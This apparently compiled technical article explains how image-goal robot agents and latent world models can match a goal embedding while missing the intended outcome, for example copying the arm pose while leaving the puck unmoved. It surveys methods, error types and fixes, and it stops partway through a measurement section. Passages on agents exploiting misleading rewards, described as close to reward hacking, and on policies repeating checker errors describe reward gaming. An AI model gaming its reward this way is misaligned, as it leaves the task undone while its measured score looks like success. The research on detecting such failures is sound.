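# Visual goal-reaching agents that match the goal embedding but miss the intended outcome

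## How a picture becomes a goal and a reward

An image-goal agent is a real or simulated robot that takes its instructions as pictures. A user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, called the *goal image*, and the agent acts to make its own camera view resemble it. A neural network called an *encoder* usually converts each image into a shorter list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists measures the resemblance. A smaller distance counts as a closer match. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs little more than a camera. Its known weakness is that the distance can become small while the task remains undone. For instance, a robot may copy the pose of the arm in the picture but leave the object where it was.

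Suppose a robot arm has to push a small puck across a table to the place shown in a photograph. To make the photograph, someone slides the puck to the target spot, moves the robot's hand to a matching position, takes the picture, and then puts everything back. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built this task both in simulation and on a real table, using a seven-jointed arm called a Sawyer. The hand moves only within a flat rectangle parallel to the table top, and each action sets its velocity. In simulation, they made the goal image by setting the simulator to the target arrangement and capturing a frame. That arrangement specifies positions for both the puck and the hand, so the picture always shows both.

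The simulator also stores the true positions, which the researchers use to measure how far the puck and the hand end up from their targets. A physical test of this kind, such as whether the puck lies within a few centimetres of its target, is the *true success criterion*. The learning program has no access to this test because it receives only camera images from the scene.

### Giving a learning agent a goal

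In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually adjusts its *policy*, the rule that maps its observations to actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward function defines a single task, so if the task changes, somebody has to write a new reward function and train the agent again.

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning adds the goal as an extra input. The policy becomes π(s, g), which picks an action given the current state s and a goal g, and the reward becomes r(s, g), which depends on both. Training maximises the expected total reward averaged over many goals, with later rewards discounted, and one trained policy can then serve any goal of the same kind. Most algorithms in this area also learn a function Q(s, a, g), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s while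 pursuing g. After an action leads from s to a new state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a, g) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g),

that is, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best available next action a′, where γ is the discount factor.

The extra input permits *goal relabelling*. The program stores each step of experience in a memory as a record of the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward. The first three items describe what physically happened, whatever the agent was trying to do, so the program can swap in a different goal, recompute the reward, and train as if the agent had been pursuing the new goal. A push that missed the left corner is still a record of how to get the puck to where it ended up. One trip across the table can yield a very large number of training examples, provided the program can compute r(s, g) for any state and goal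 without asking a person.

How should it compute r(s, g)? Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, set out the two standard answers. The first pays 1 when the state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise. This corresponds directly to what the designer wants, but it is hard to learn from, because an arm that nudges a puck about at random almost never earns anything and gets no hint about which nudges were better. The second pays according to distance:

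r(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)),

where φ and ψ map the state and the goal into a common space and d is a distance in that space. Now every bit of progress counts. If a sensor reported the position of the puck, d could simply be the number of centimetres between the puck and its target, and there would be little more to say.

In most real settings, a robot has sensors for its own joints but none that measure the positions of objects such as a puck, a cup or a towel. Engineers can build a perception system to track one particular object, but they have to repeat the work for each new object. As Nair and colleagues point out, a fixed list of coordinates is also poorly suited to representing a table that holds two objects today and none tomorrow, whereas an image has the same number of pixels in either case. With images, a person can specify a goal without writing any code, by arranging a scene and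 photographing it.

The drawback of using a picture as the goal is that the reward has to come from comparing pictures. Comparing them pixel by pixel works poorly, because two nearly identical physical arrangements can produce very different pixels. The agent therefore uses an encoder to turn each picture into an embedding and compares the embeddings.

### The variational autoencoder and the latent distance

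The encoder that Nair and colleagues used comes from a *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. A VAE consists of two networks that train together on a pile of images. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. The encoder's output for a given image s is actually a small cloud of possible codes rather than one code: a Gaussian distribution q(z | s), with a mean and a variance for each number in the code. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

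E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction. The program draws a code z from the encoder's cloud, passes it to the decoder, and computes the probability the decoder assigns to the original image's pixels. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's cloud departs from p(z), a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If the encoder produced this same Gaussian for every image, the penalty would be zero, but the code would carry no information about the image. To distinguish images, the encoder has to shift and narrow its clouds, which increases the penalty. The penalty therefore limits how much information about the image the code can carry.

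The weight β sets how heavily the formula penalizes information in the code. As β increases, the code keeps less detail, retaining only the information that most improves the reconstruction. Nair and colleagues set β to 5 and found that values between roughly 1 and 10 worked. Neither term of the formula contains anything specific to pucks, hands or tasks.

After training, the program drops the cloud and keeps its centre, so that e(s) denotes the mean code for image s. The encoding of the goal image, e(g), is the *goal embedding*. The reward is then

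r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖,

the negative of the ordinary straight-line distance between the two codes. This is the *latent distance*, "latent" being the usual word for the space in which the codes live. For a toy example with only two numbers per code, suppose the goal image encodes to (0.5, −1.0) and the current camera view to (0.9, −0.7). The differences are 0.4 and 0.3, the distance is 0.5, and the agent receives a reward of −0.5. If the next action brings the view's code closer to the goal's, the reward rises towards its maximum of zero.

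Nair and colleagues offer a probabilistic interpretation of the distance between codes. If each number in the code is weighted by how certain the encoder is about it, reducing the distance amounts to reaching states whose images make the goal's code more probable under the encoder. They derived the reward in this weighted form but used the unweighted form, which did better in their comparison of reward types. The argument covers only the probability of codes, so experiments are needed to show whether a probable code also means that the puck is in the right place.

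### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

Nair and colleagues call their full method RIG, for reinforcement learning with imagined goals. It uses the VAE to compress camera images, compute rewards, and generate practice goals.

1. An exploration policy moves the arm about at random while the camera saves images, 10,000 of them for this task.
2. The VAE trains on these images. Since the resulting codes never match the standard Gaussian exactly, the program fits a new Gaussian to the codes it actually obtained.
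3. At the start of each practice episode the program draws a random code from the fitted Gaussian and declares it the goal. No photograph corresponds to this code. It is a point in the latent space that a picture of some plausible arrangement might occupy, and this is the sense in which the goals are imagined.
4. The policy receives the code of the current view and the code of the goal, and outputs a velocity for the hand, to which the program adds some noise so that the arm keeps trying new things. Every step goes into the memory.
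5. When training draws a step from the memory, the program relabels it. Half of the goals are fresh draws from the Gaussian, and half are codes of images that the camera recorded later in the same episode. The program recomputes the reward as the negative distance between the chosen goal and the code of the view after the action.
6. An off-the-shelf algorithm for continuous actions, TD3, updates Q and the policy on the relabelled steps. Every so often the VAE trains further on images from practice, because a better policy reaches arrangements that random motion never produced.

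The two sources of goals in step 5 complement each other. Goals from later in the same episode are certain to be reachable because the arm reached them, but they stay close to what has already happened. Goals drawn from the Gaussian cover a wider range.

At test time, a user supplies a real photograph. The encoder converts it into a goal embedding, and the policy takes that embedding as its goal and moves the arm. The policy no longer needs a reward, but its behavior still reflects the reward it was trained on. None of the six steps uses the puck's position, so success for the learner means being near the goal embedding.

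### Planning with a latent world model

RIG uses the latent distance to train a policy. Another approach, which became common in 2025 and 2026, uses the distance when the agent acts. Instead of a trained policy, the agent has a *latent world model*, which consists of an encoder and a predictor that forecasts how the encoding will change under a given sequence of actions. To act, the agent tries many action sequences inside the model and picks one that seems to end near the goal.

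LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a compact example with about 15 million parameters. It learns from recorded episodes of images and actions, without rewards or task labels. During training, the predictor receives the encoding of the current image and the action, and learns to output the encoding of the next image. The encoder could make this prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same encoding, so a second loss term pushes the encodings, taken together, towards a Gaussian distribution. Unlike a VAE, the model is trained without a decoder and does not have to reproduce pixels, so whether the encoding retains a piece of information depends mainly on how predictable that information is.

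Given a goal image, planning goes through a loop.

*Encode.* The encoder converts the current view and the goal image into codes.

Given a candidate sequence of actions, the predictor computes the next code from the current one, then computes each later code from its own previous output until the sequence ends.

A sequence's score is ‖z_predicted − z_goal‖², the squared distance between the last predicted code and the goal embedding, and lower is better. Squaring doesn't change which sequence is best, so the score measures the same thing as RIG's reward with the sign reversed. The route to the last code doesn't affect the score.

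The planner cannot try every action sequence, so it searches with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). It draws candidate sequences at random from a Gaussian, scores them, refits the Gaussian to the best-scoring few, called elites, and draws again. Over several rounds, the candidates concentrate in a region that scores well, but this region may not contain the best plan overall.

The agent carries out the plan or its first part, takes a new picture, and replans. Control engineers call this model predictive control. It lets the agent correct for wrong predictions.

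Each plan in LeWorldModel covers 25 time steps, divided into five blocks of five consecutive actions. Each round of the search draws 300 candidate plans and keeps 30 elites. The planner runs 30 rounds on Push-T, a pushing task, and 10 on the other tasks, so it scores 9,000 or 3,000 candidates for each final plan. It then executes the mean of the final Gaussian. Zhang and Li (2026) observe in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that CEM planners of this type never score that averaged plan. LeWorldModel carries out all 25 steps before it replans. Episodes on two of the test tasks, TwoRoom and OGBench-Cube, allow 50 steps, so the agent gets only two plans to reach the goal.

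Three related systems that appear throughout the recent literature differ from LeWorldModel mostly in where the encoder comes from and what the planner compares.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, and trains only the predictor. DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision network that learned from a large collection of images without labels. Where LeWorldModel summarises an image in one vector, DINO-WM keeps a 14-by-14 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image, with 384 numbers per patch. The quantity to minimise is again the squared distance to the goal, now taken over the whole grid. Zhou and colleagues chose patches because a grid preserves information about where things are.

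Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the name JEPA-WM in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* for the whole family of world models that learn dynamics only by predicting encodings, without reconstructing images or predicting rewards. Later papers, including Zhang and Li's, also use it for the particular model that Terver and colleagues recommended and released. That model keeps the frozen DINOv2 encoder, or uses its successor DINOv3 for realistic scenes. During training, its predictor works from its own earlier outputs for several steps, as it does during planning. In most of the simulated tasks, the model also takes in *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own position. The planning cost is then the visual distance plus 0.1 times the distance between the proprioceptive encodings, so it deliberately includes the robot's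 own position. Terver and colleagues compared several search methods and distances and found that CEM with the squared distance worked best overall. For most tasks, the released planner uses 30 rounds of 300 candidates, as LeWorldModel does on Push-T, but keeps only 10 elites.

V-JEPA 2-AC is the member of the family that runs on physical robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) froze an encoder trained on a very large collection of internet video, then trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They ran the system on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. The planner minimizes the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between codes, which does not give large differences the extra weight that a squared distance would. In a comparison of planning speed, the system looked one action ahead,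 drew 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, and took 16 seconds per action. It executes only the first action of each plan before it observes the scene again. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the researchers supplied three goal pictures, which the planner pursued in turn: the object in the gripper for 4 time steps, the object near its destination for 10, and the object in place for 4.

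### The recurring test tasks

Many papers use the same few tasks. In most of these tasks, the goal image comes from a simulator or a recorded episode. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical goal around 25 steps ahead of the starting point.

- **PointMaze** asks the agent to steer a ball through a maze to a goal position by applying forces to it, so the ball has momentum and does not stop on command.
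- **TwoRoom** shows a dot in one of two rooms, which has to reach a point in the other room through the single door in the wall between them. DINO-WM's version of this task is called Wall.
- **Sawyer puck pushing** is the scene from the beginning of this section, with a target for the puck and another for the hand.
- **Push-T** takes place on a flat surface, where a round pusher must bring a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. In the version common among latent world models the pusher has to end up in the right place too. The success test that Zhang and Li used requires the combined position error of pusher and block to stay below 20 simulator units and the block's angle to be within 20 degrees.
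- **Meta-World** is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a Sawyer arm. In two of them, reach and reach-wall, the gripper only has to get to a point in space, and in reach-wall that point lies beyond a wall; other tasks require the arm to move an object.
- **OGBench-Cube** has a simulated arm pick up a cube and place it at a target location.

In PointMaze and TwoRoom, only the agent's body moves. In the pushing and placing tasks, the picture also shows a movable object, which is usually what the user cares about.

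## What it means to match the embedding without achieving the outcome

Two sets of states are enough to define the failure. One set, T(g), contains every state that meets the true success criterion for the goal g. If the criterion is that the puck lies within 4 cm of its target, T(g) includes every arrangement with the puck inside that circle, wherever the hand happens to be. The other set, A(g), contains the states that the latent distance accepts, meaning those whose camera image has an encoding within some threshold ε of the goal embedding:

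A(g) = { s : ‖e(s) − e(g)‖ < ε }.

A *false positive* is a state in A(g) that lies outside T(g). An agent that finishes in such a state has matched the embedding without achieving the outcome. A *false negative* is a state in T(g) that lies outside A(g). In that case the task is done, but the latent distance is still large. The four combinations look like this for a goal picture that shows the hand and the puck some distance apart.

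| | Puck within 4 cm of its target | Puck further away |
|---|---|---|
| **Small latent distance** | Correct acceptance: the puck is on its target and the hand is where the picture shows it. | False positive: the hand is where the picture shows it, but the puck has not moved. |
| **Large latent distance** | False negative: the puck is on its target, but the hand has stopped on the far side of the table. | Correct rejection: the hand is in the wrong place and the puck has not moved. |

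The top-right case is familiar. In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) tested Skew-Fit, which, like RIG, computes its reward from a single VAE code for the whole scene. The puck tasks had hurdles on the table, and the goal pictures put the arm and the puck in different places. The trained policy matched the arm's position in the goal picture but not the puck's.

A few methods use a threshold to decide when an embedding matches the goal. *Wish you were here* (2021), for example, gives a reward of 1 when the latent distance falls below ε and 0 otherwise. RIG and LeWorldModel have no threshold, so anyone who wants to count their false positives has to choose one. A larger ε produces more false positives, and a smaller one produces more false negatives.

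Comparing two outcomes avoids having to choose a threshold for a match. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) restored the simulator to a decision point in a failed LeWorldModel run on OGBench-Cube and executed an alternative plan that the search had considered. The original plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while the alternative left it 1.49 cm away and succeeded. Yet when they encoded the two real outcomes, the failure had the lower cost (207.37 against 345.24), so any threshold that accepted the success would also accept the failure.

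### Which error does more damage

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, applied the same distinction to rewards. They assume an unknown function f that maps each observation to the true state. A false positive reward occurs when the program gives a positive reward for an observation o although the true state f(o) should receive a negative one. A false negative reward is the reverse. They argue that without a perfect way to recover the state, any reward computed from observations will contain at least one of these errors, so a designer should know which is worse.

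They tested this on a simulated reaching task without images. The agent observed the three-dimensional position of the hand and controlled where it moved, and the true reward was positive whenever the hand came within a set distance of the goal. The researchers then corrupted the reward by flipping, with a fixed probability, either negative rewards to positive (false positives) or positive rewards to negative (false negatives). They trained the same algorithm, DDPG with goal relabelling, at increasing rates of each error. The agent still learned the task at very high false negative rates, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose.

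They explain that a false positive rewards the agent in a state where the task is undone, so training pushes it towards that state again. A false negative only withholds a reward. As long as the agent still receives a reward in some other successful states, it can learn to reach those, perhaps more slowly and by a less direct route.

This is a good explanation of what a misleading image distance does, but it fits the experiment less well, because the experiment flipped rewards at random. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, had analysed noise of this kind. Suppose successes lose their reward with probability e₊ and failures gain one with probability e₋. The average gap between the reward for success and the reward for failure then shrinks from r₊ − r₋ to

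(1 − e₊ − e₋)(r₊ − r₋).

The two error rates enter this formula in the same way, and as long as they add up to less than 1, success still receives more reward on average. The difference Lin and colleagues observed must therefore come from the learning process, probably partly because failures are much more common early in training. If 1 step in 100 succeeds, a 10% false negative rate removes a tenth of the genuine rewards, while a 10% false positive rate adds about ten spurious rewards for every genuine one.

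Errors in a latent distance are systematic. If copying the arm pose scores well with the puck untouched, it will score well every time, and averaging won't correct the error. The reaching experiment may therefore understate the harm.

Later research, much of it on language models trained with rewards from an automatic answer checker, supports the distinction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when the checker's errors are random, the model keeps improving as long as the checker approves correct answers more often than wrong ones. The errors mainly slow its learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines systematic errors, in which the checker accepts wrong numbers close to the right one. A checker that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer gave fewer false positives at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.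 *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews this literature, concludes that the damage depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it.

The asymmetry between false positives and false negatives is less settled. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a high-level controller issues commands and a success detector decides when each is complete. The researchers corrupted the detector's verdicts at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. The lowest rate did no harm. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance drastically, probably because the controller moved on before the previous command was finished, while false negatives did moderate damage. The researchers add that their errors were independent from moment to moment, so the detector usually had another chance to catch a missed success soon afterwards, whereas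 a real detector might keep missing it for a long time.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of language models, found little difference between the effects of false positives and false negatives. With 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, the best average test reward was 0.878; with the rates exchanged, it was 0.896. The paper warns against concluding from such swaps that one kind of error is generally preferable. For image goals, the main reason to worry more about false positives is that an agent can repeat them.

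### A reward with no false positives

Lin and colleagues responded with an *indicator reward*, which is +1 when the new camera image is identical to the goal image and −1 otherwise. The accepted set then contains only the goal image. If the images are identical, so are the states, and the goal state is a success by definition, so a failure can never earn the positive reward.

The guarantee holds only if each image corresponds to one state. When the arm hides the puck from the camera, two different puck positions can produce the same picture. Setting ε to zero in the latent space would guarantee even less, because an encoder can map two different images to the same code.

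In a continuous world, two camera images are practically never identical, so an agent pursuing its original goals would receive a reward of −1 at every step. Goal relabelling makes the method workable because it can replace the original goal with the image that a step produced, which gives an exact match and a reward of +1. Lin and colleagues do this for 45% of replayed steps. For another 45% they use an image from later in the same episode, and for the remaining 10% they keep the original goal. They call this mixture *reward balancing* because it keeps the numbers of positive and negative rewards roughly equal.

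Many of the negative rewards are still false. A later image may show the hand only a few millimetres from its current position, close enough to count as success, but the indicator reward will still be −1. *Reward filtering* uses the learned value Q to remove some of these cases. With a reward of +1 for staying at the goal, a step that reaches it is worth 1/(1 − γ) under the best policy. A step that misses is worth at most −1 + γ/(1 − γ), because the agent receives −1 at least once. In the 50-step tasks γ is 0.98, so the two values are 50 and 48. If a step has a negative reward but its Q exceeds the midpoint, 49, the program discards it as a probable false negative.

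The researchers compared the indicator method with an "oracle" that received rewards based on the true state, and with three learned rewards: one from an ordinary autoencoder, one from a VAE as in RIG, and one from a network trained for planning. All the policies received colour and depth images. The tests included two simulated reaching tasks and one in which a robot had three pushes to move a 15-link rope into a target shape. The indicator method nearly equalled the oracle on all three. Only the indicator method and the oracle learned the rope task to reasonable accuracy, and Lin and colleagues attribute the failure of the learned rewards to agents exploiting states that scored well without meeting the goal. The indicator method also came close to the oracle on a reaching task with a real Sawyer arm. Without balancing and filtering, training on the real arm eventually diverged.

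These results are encouraging, but they come from two training runs per condition, and only the rope task has an object to move. They therefore don't show how well the method would work when a goal image contains both a hand and a puck.

The theory bounds the extra steps an agent may need to reach the exact goal image rather than any successful state. Let t₁ be the smallest number of steps from the current view to any successful state, and let d be the largest number needed to travel between two successful states by the quickest route. An agent that heads for the exact goal image can enter the successful set and then cross it, so it needs at most t₁ + d steps. If t₁ is 20 and d is 5, the worst case is 25 steps instead of 20. In a reaching task d is small, but if success means only that the puck is on its target, the successful set includes every hand position, and d includes the time to bring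 the hand into the pictured pose. The indicator reward avoids false positives by requiring the entire picture, including parts the user may not care about. The bound assumes that the agent has learned the best policy and that the goal image is reachable.

The indicator reward is also useless to a planner like LeWorldModel's. No predicted encoding will exactly equal the goal embedding, so every candidate plan would receive the same score.

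### Failures that need a different explanation

When a robot stops with the puck in the wrong place, one has to encode the final camera image and measure its distance from the goal embedding to tell whether the run is a false positive.

If the distance to the goal embedding is still large, the search or policy may have failed to bring the agent near it. In that case, the poor reward or cost was accurate. For example, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, on sixteen Meta-World tasks. Planning still failed when the target was beyond the five steps that the planner looked ahead.

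A world model can also predict that a plan will end near the goal embedding when the real outcome will not. In another decision that Zeng and colleagues replayed, the chosen plan had a predicted cost of 2.87, but encoding the real outcome gave 227.16. An alternative plan, which succeeded, had a predicted cost of 55.00 and a real one of 81.32. The latent distance ranked the two real outcomes correctly, so the error was in the prediction. A search tends to find such errors because, as *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out, it concentrates on action sequences that the model's mistakes make look favourable.

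Sometimes the agent reaches a local minimum of the embedding distance, where every small movement raises the cost even though the cost is still well above its value at the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) maps such low-cost regions in TwoRoom, where they trapped the agent far from its target. A threshold ε set from known successes would usually reject these states, but a loose enough ε turns a deep local minimum into a false positive.

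Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, sorted failures in a similar way on a real robot that arranged pairs of objects. Their system used a learned success classifier instead of a latent distance. They attributed a failure to the classifier if it misjudged the final image or rejected a correct plan, and to the planner otherwise. About half of the failures on single tasks came from the planner or its video predictions, so counting failed episodes alone would have considerably overstated the classifier's errors.

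The definition applies whether the agent reached the state by accident or through long training on a misleading reward. The second case is closest to what researchers call reward hacking.

### When the picture is ambiguous

A goal picture does not determine T(g), which the discussion so far has taken as known. The photograph in the puck task shows a hand as well as a puck, so an agent that copies the hand's pose has reproduced part of what the user showed it. In that case, it is unclear whether the reward is wrong or the instruction was incomplete.

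ROLL attributes the failure to the reward. It argues that a goal in manipulation tasks usually refers to the movable objects, so a reward that also counts the arm's position is distorted. Xie and colleagues also considered the arm's position irrelevant to success, so they randomized it in every training image.

The goal image itself may also be at fault. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) say that goal images "over-specify" a task, because an image meant to show where one object should go also fixes the position of the robot and everything else on the table. They tested a planner that tried to minimize pixel distance to a goal image on six simulated tasks involving a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. It did about as well as random actions, and they observed it trying to match the arm's position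 instead of handling the objects. A goal image can also specify too little. *Rearrangement* (2020) gives the example of an object outside the frame, which could be in any of several places.

The arm's position is sometimes part of the intended outcome. *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that takes images of intermediate goals as input. These images specify where the arm and gripper should be as well as what should happen to the objects. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, but an image can show it. When V-JEPA 2-AC receives an image of an object in the gripper, the gripper's position is part of the goal.

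Both views are easier to judge when the instruction is written as a test of success. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) lists criteria of both kinds. Its cube task requires only that the block end within 4 cm of its goal position, which corresponds to "put the puck here". Its stacking task also requires the hand to be within 2 cm of its own goal position, which is close to "reproduce this scene".

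An agent that copies the pose but leaves the puck behind fails both criteria, so a small latent distance is a false positive under either one. The criteria give different results for an agent that places the puck correctly and then moves its hand away. If the goal means "put the puck here", this agent has succeeded, and a large latent distance is a false negative. If it means "reproduce this scene", the agent has failed, and the large distance is correct. This ambiguity is a good reason to question whether such large distances are false negatives, but it does not justify a small distance for the copied pose, which is a failure under both readings.

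Partial failures are harder to rank when the goal image doesn't show which parts of the scene the user cares about. For example, one state might have the hand exactly right and the puck 10 cm off, while another has the reverse. If the user wanted the puck moved, a reward that scores the first state higher is wrong. If the user wanted the whole scene matched, both states fail, and the image doesn't specify how to weigh a centimetre of puck error against a centimetre of hand error. The encoder determines that weighting, even though nobody chose it.

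Copying the pose in the goal image can count as success only if the puck doesn't need to move. This can happen often when goal images come from recorded episodes. Hara and Suzuki took each goal from 25 steps after the starting point in a demonstration. In 980 of their 2,000 stacking trials, the object started within 4 cm of its goal position, so the robot could succeed by moving only its hand. In 745 of the 2,000 cube trials, where the success criterion ignores the hand, the starting state already counted as a success.

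Users can reduce the ambiguity by giving more than one picture. Xie and colleagues supplied five images of success for each new task, and they had already trained their classifier on 122 other tasks in which the arm's position varied freely. Users can also give the target as numbers. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), the target for OGBench-Cube is the cube's pose, so the arm can end in any position.

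## Why the robot arm outweighs the object in an image distance

An image distance adds up differences over the whole picture, so anything that fills more of the picture contributes more to the total. In images of a robot at work, the arm usually fills much more of the picture than the object.

### An illustrative calculation

In a made-up example image, the background has brightness 0 and everything else has brightness 1. The arm covers 20 by 20 pixels, or 400, and the puck covers 4 by 4, or 16. The squared distance between the current view and the goal image is the sum of the squared differences at each pixel, so every pixel that differs adds 1.

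Suppose the puck is on its target but the arm doesn't overlap its position in the goal image. The 400 pixels where the goal image shows the arm are now background, and the 400 pixels the arm now covers are background in the goal image, so the displaced arm adds 800 to the error. A displaced puck adds 16 + 16 = 32. If the agent can match only one of the two, its error is 25 times smaller when it matches the arm and misses the puck. Taking the square root reduces the ratio to 5 to 1 but doesn't change the ranking.

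A complete match has a distance of 0, so a perfect search would still find the right outcome, but nearly perfect outcomes score badly. Suppose the arm starts where it is in the goal image and the puck starts off target, which gives a distance of 32. To move the puck, the arm has to leave that position, push, and come back. If it comes back one pixel to the side, it uncovers a strip of 20 pixels and covers 20 new ones, which gives a distance of 40. The agent then scores worse than if it had stayed still, even though the puck is on target.

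| Final state (illustrative) | Arm's share | Puck's share | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and puck both match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm matches, puck not moved | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Puck on target, arm one pixel off | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Puck on target, arm far away | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The puck's share of the error also stops changing once the puck no longer overlaps its target silhouette. As the puck slides straight off the target, its share grows by 8 per pixel until it reaches 32 at four pixels. It then stays at 32, so an agent that pushes the puck from 50 pixels away to 5 does not reduce the error. The arm's share levels off too, but only after 20 pixels, so it gives the agent a useful signal over five times the range.

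Contrast matters as well as area. Because the differences are squared, a puck with five times the arm's contrast would add 32 × 25 = 800 to the distance, as much as the arm does. A pale puck on a pale table would add less than 32.

### Designated pixels, an early way round the problem

In *Robustness via Retrying*, Ebert, Dasari and colleagues (2018) had Sawyer arms push objects at random, trained a video prediction model on 20,000 of these recordings, and used the cross-entropy method to search for actions whose predicted video led to the goal. They considered scoring each predicted image by its pixel-wise difference from the goal image but decided against it. They note that when an object doesn't overlap its position in the goal image, small changes in the actions leave the score unchanged. The predicted images were also blurry, which can make a pixel-wise comparison meaningless.

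They considered a second whole-image score, based on motion. A program can estimate how far each pixel would have to move to turn the predicted image into the goal image, and then average those distances. This removes the flat region, because a puck 50 pixels away needs a longer movement than one 5 pixels away, but it still weights objects by area. In the example above, an arm 5 pixels off contributes 400 × 5 = 2,000 to the total, while a puck 50 pixels off contributes only 16 × 50 = 800. Ebert and colleagues warn that a planner using such a score tries to match the arm and ignores smaller objects.

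*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), a longer article that combines several of the group's papers, describes the same behaviour under the plain pixel difference as a common failure and attributes it to shadows as well as the arm. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) repeats the diagnosis and proposes scoring the robot and the rest of the scene separately.

The 2018 solution was to let the user point at the object. The user clicks on a pixel of the object in the first camera image, and then on the place where that pixel should end up. The prediction model generates future frames largely by shifting the pixels of earlier ones, so it can also forecast where one particular pixel will go. The program starts with a map that has probability 1 at the chosen pixel and 0 everywhere else, and applies to this map the same shifts that the model applies to the image. After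 t steps, the map gives the probability that the pixel has reached each location. The cost of a plan is

c = Σₜ E[‖dₜ − d_g‖],

where dₜ is the uncertain position of the pixel at step t, d_g is its destination, and the sum runs over all the predicted steps. If the model gives the pixel an 80% chance of being 10 pixels from its destination and a 20% chance of being 30 pixels away, that step costs 14. Every pixel of progress lowers the cost, however far the object still has to go, and the arm doesn't appear in the formula.

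The robot replans after every action, so it needs to know where the chosen pixel is now. An earlier version of the method relied on the model's own forecast, and the errors accumulated until the robot had in effect lost track of the object. *Robustness via Retrying* replaced this with *registration*, which means finding the same point in two different images. A second network takes the current image and the start image and produces a flow map, an arrow for each pixel of the start image leading to the matching pixel in the current one. If the user clicked on d₀, the object is now at

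d₀ + F(d₀),

where F(d₀) is the arrow at the clicked pixel. In practice the program takes the median arrow from a small neighbourhood, which is more stable. It can do the same with a goal image if the user has marked the object there too. The network matches the images as wholes, but the program reads only the arrows around the marked points, so the arm's arrows don't affect the cost.

Registration tends to fail when the object has moved a long way between the two images. As the object travels, it becomes harder to match with the start image and easier to match with the goal image. The program therefore computes a cost from each match and gives more weight to the one where the colours at the marked point and the location the network found agree better. The researchers acknowledge that this check can confuse two objects of the same colour. The registration network trains without labels on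 the same recordings as the prediction model, by warping one frame of a recording onto another and reducing the remaining colour difference.

The researchers tested the method on real pushing tasks with objects the robot hadn't seen in training. A push counted as a success if the object ended within 15 pixels (about 7.5 cm) of its goal. On 15 short pushes, averaging 15 cm, the success rate was 83% whether the robot relied on the model's forecast, a standard object tracker or registration. On 20 long pushes, averaging 30 cm, it was 20% with the forecast, 45% with the tracker and 66% with registration. All three versions used designated pixels, so these results show the value of keeping track of the object but don't measure how much the robot gained by no longer comparing whole images.

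A designated pixel is also easy to lose when the arm passes in front of it. *Visual Foresight* reports a test with eight arrangements in which the robot had to push a target object around a second object without moving the second. With a prediction model that used only the previous frame, the robot moved the target 0.83 pixels closer to its goal on average, in images 64 pixels wide. With a model that could also copy from earlier frames, and so restore an object the arm had hidden, the robot moved it 10.6 pixels closer.

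This method is more work for the user than providing a photograph, because the user must mark the object and its destination in every new task. To use registration to a goal image, the user must also arrange the scene, photograph it and mark the object a second time, which Ebert and colleagues describe as a significantly greater burden. Any obstacle that should stay put also needs a mark, with the same pixel as start and destination. A single camera view fixes positions only within the picture, so a task such as lifting an object to a certain height needs two cameras. One pixel also doesn't specify the object's rotation. The marks do, however, show which part of the scene the user cares about, which a goal image doesn't.

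### Measuring the imbalance in learned encodings

RIG and the latent world models of 2024 to 2026 don't use these marks. They go back to comparing whole images, but encode them first. A good encoder could in principle correct the imbalance between arm and object, and in November 2026 Sakib and colleagues measured whether this happens.

They needed pairs of pictures that differ only in the hand or only in the object. In a simulator, they used inverse kinematics, a calculation of the joint angles that bring the hand to a chosen point, to place the arm and the object independently of each other. They did this for 30 configurations in each of eleven Meta-World tasks, nine of which require the robot to move an object. For each configuration they computed the *exchange rate*:

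(distance caused by moving only the hand by 5 cm) ÷ (distance caused by leaving only the object off target by its success threshold).

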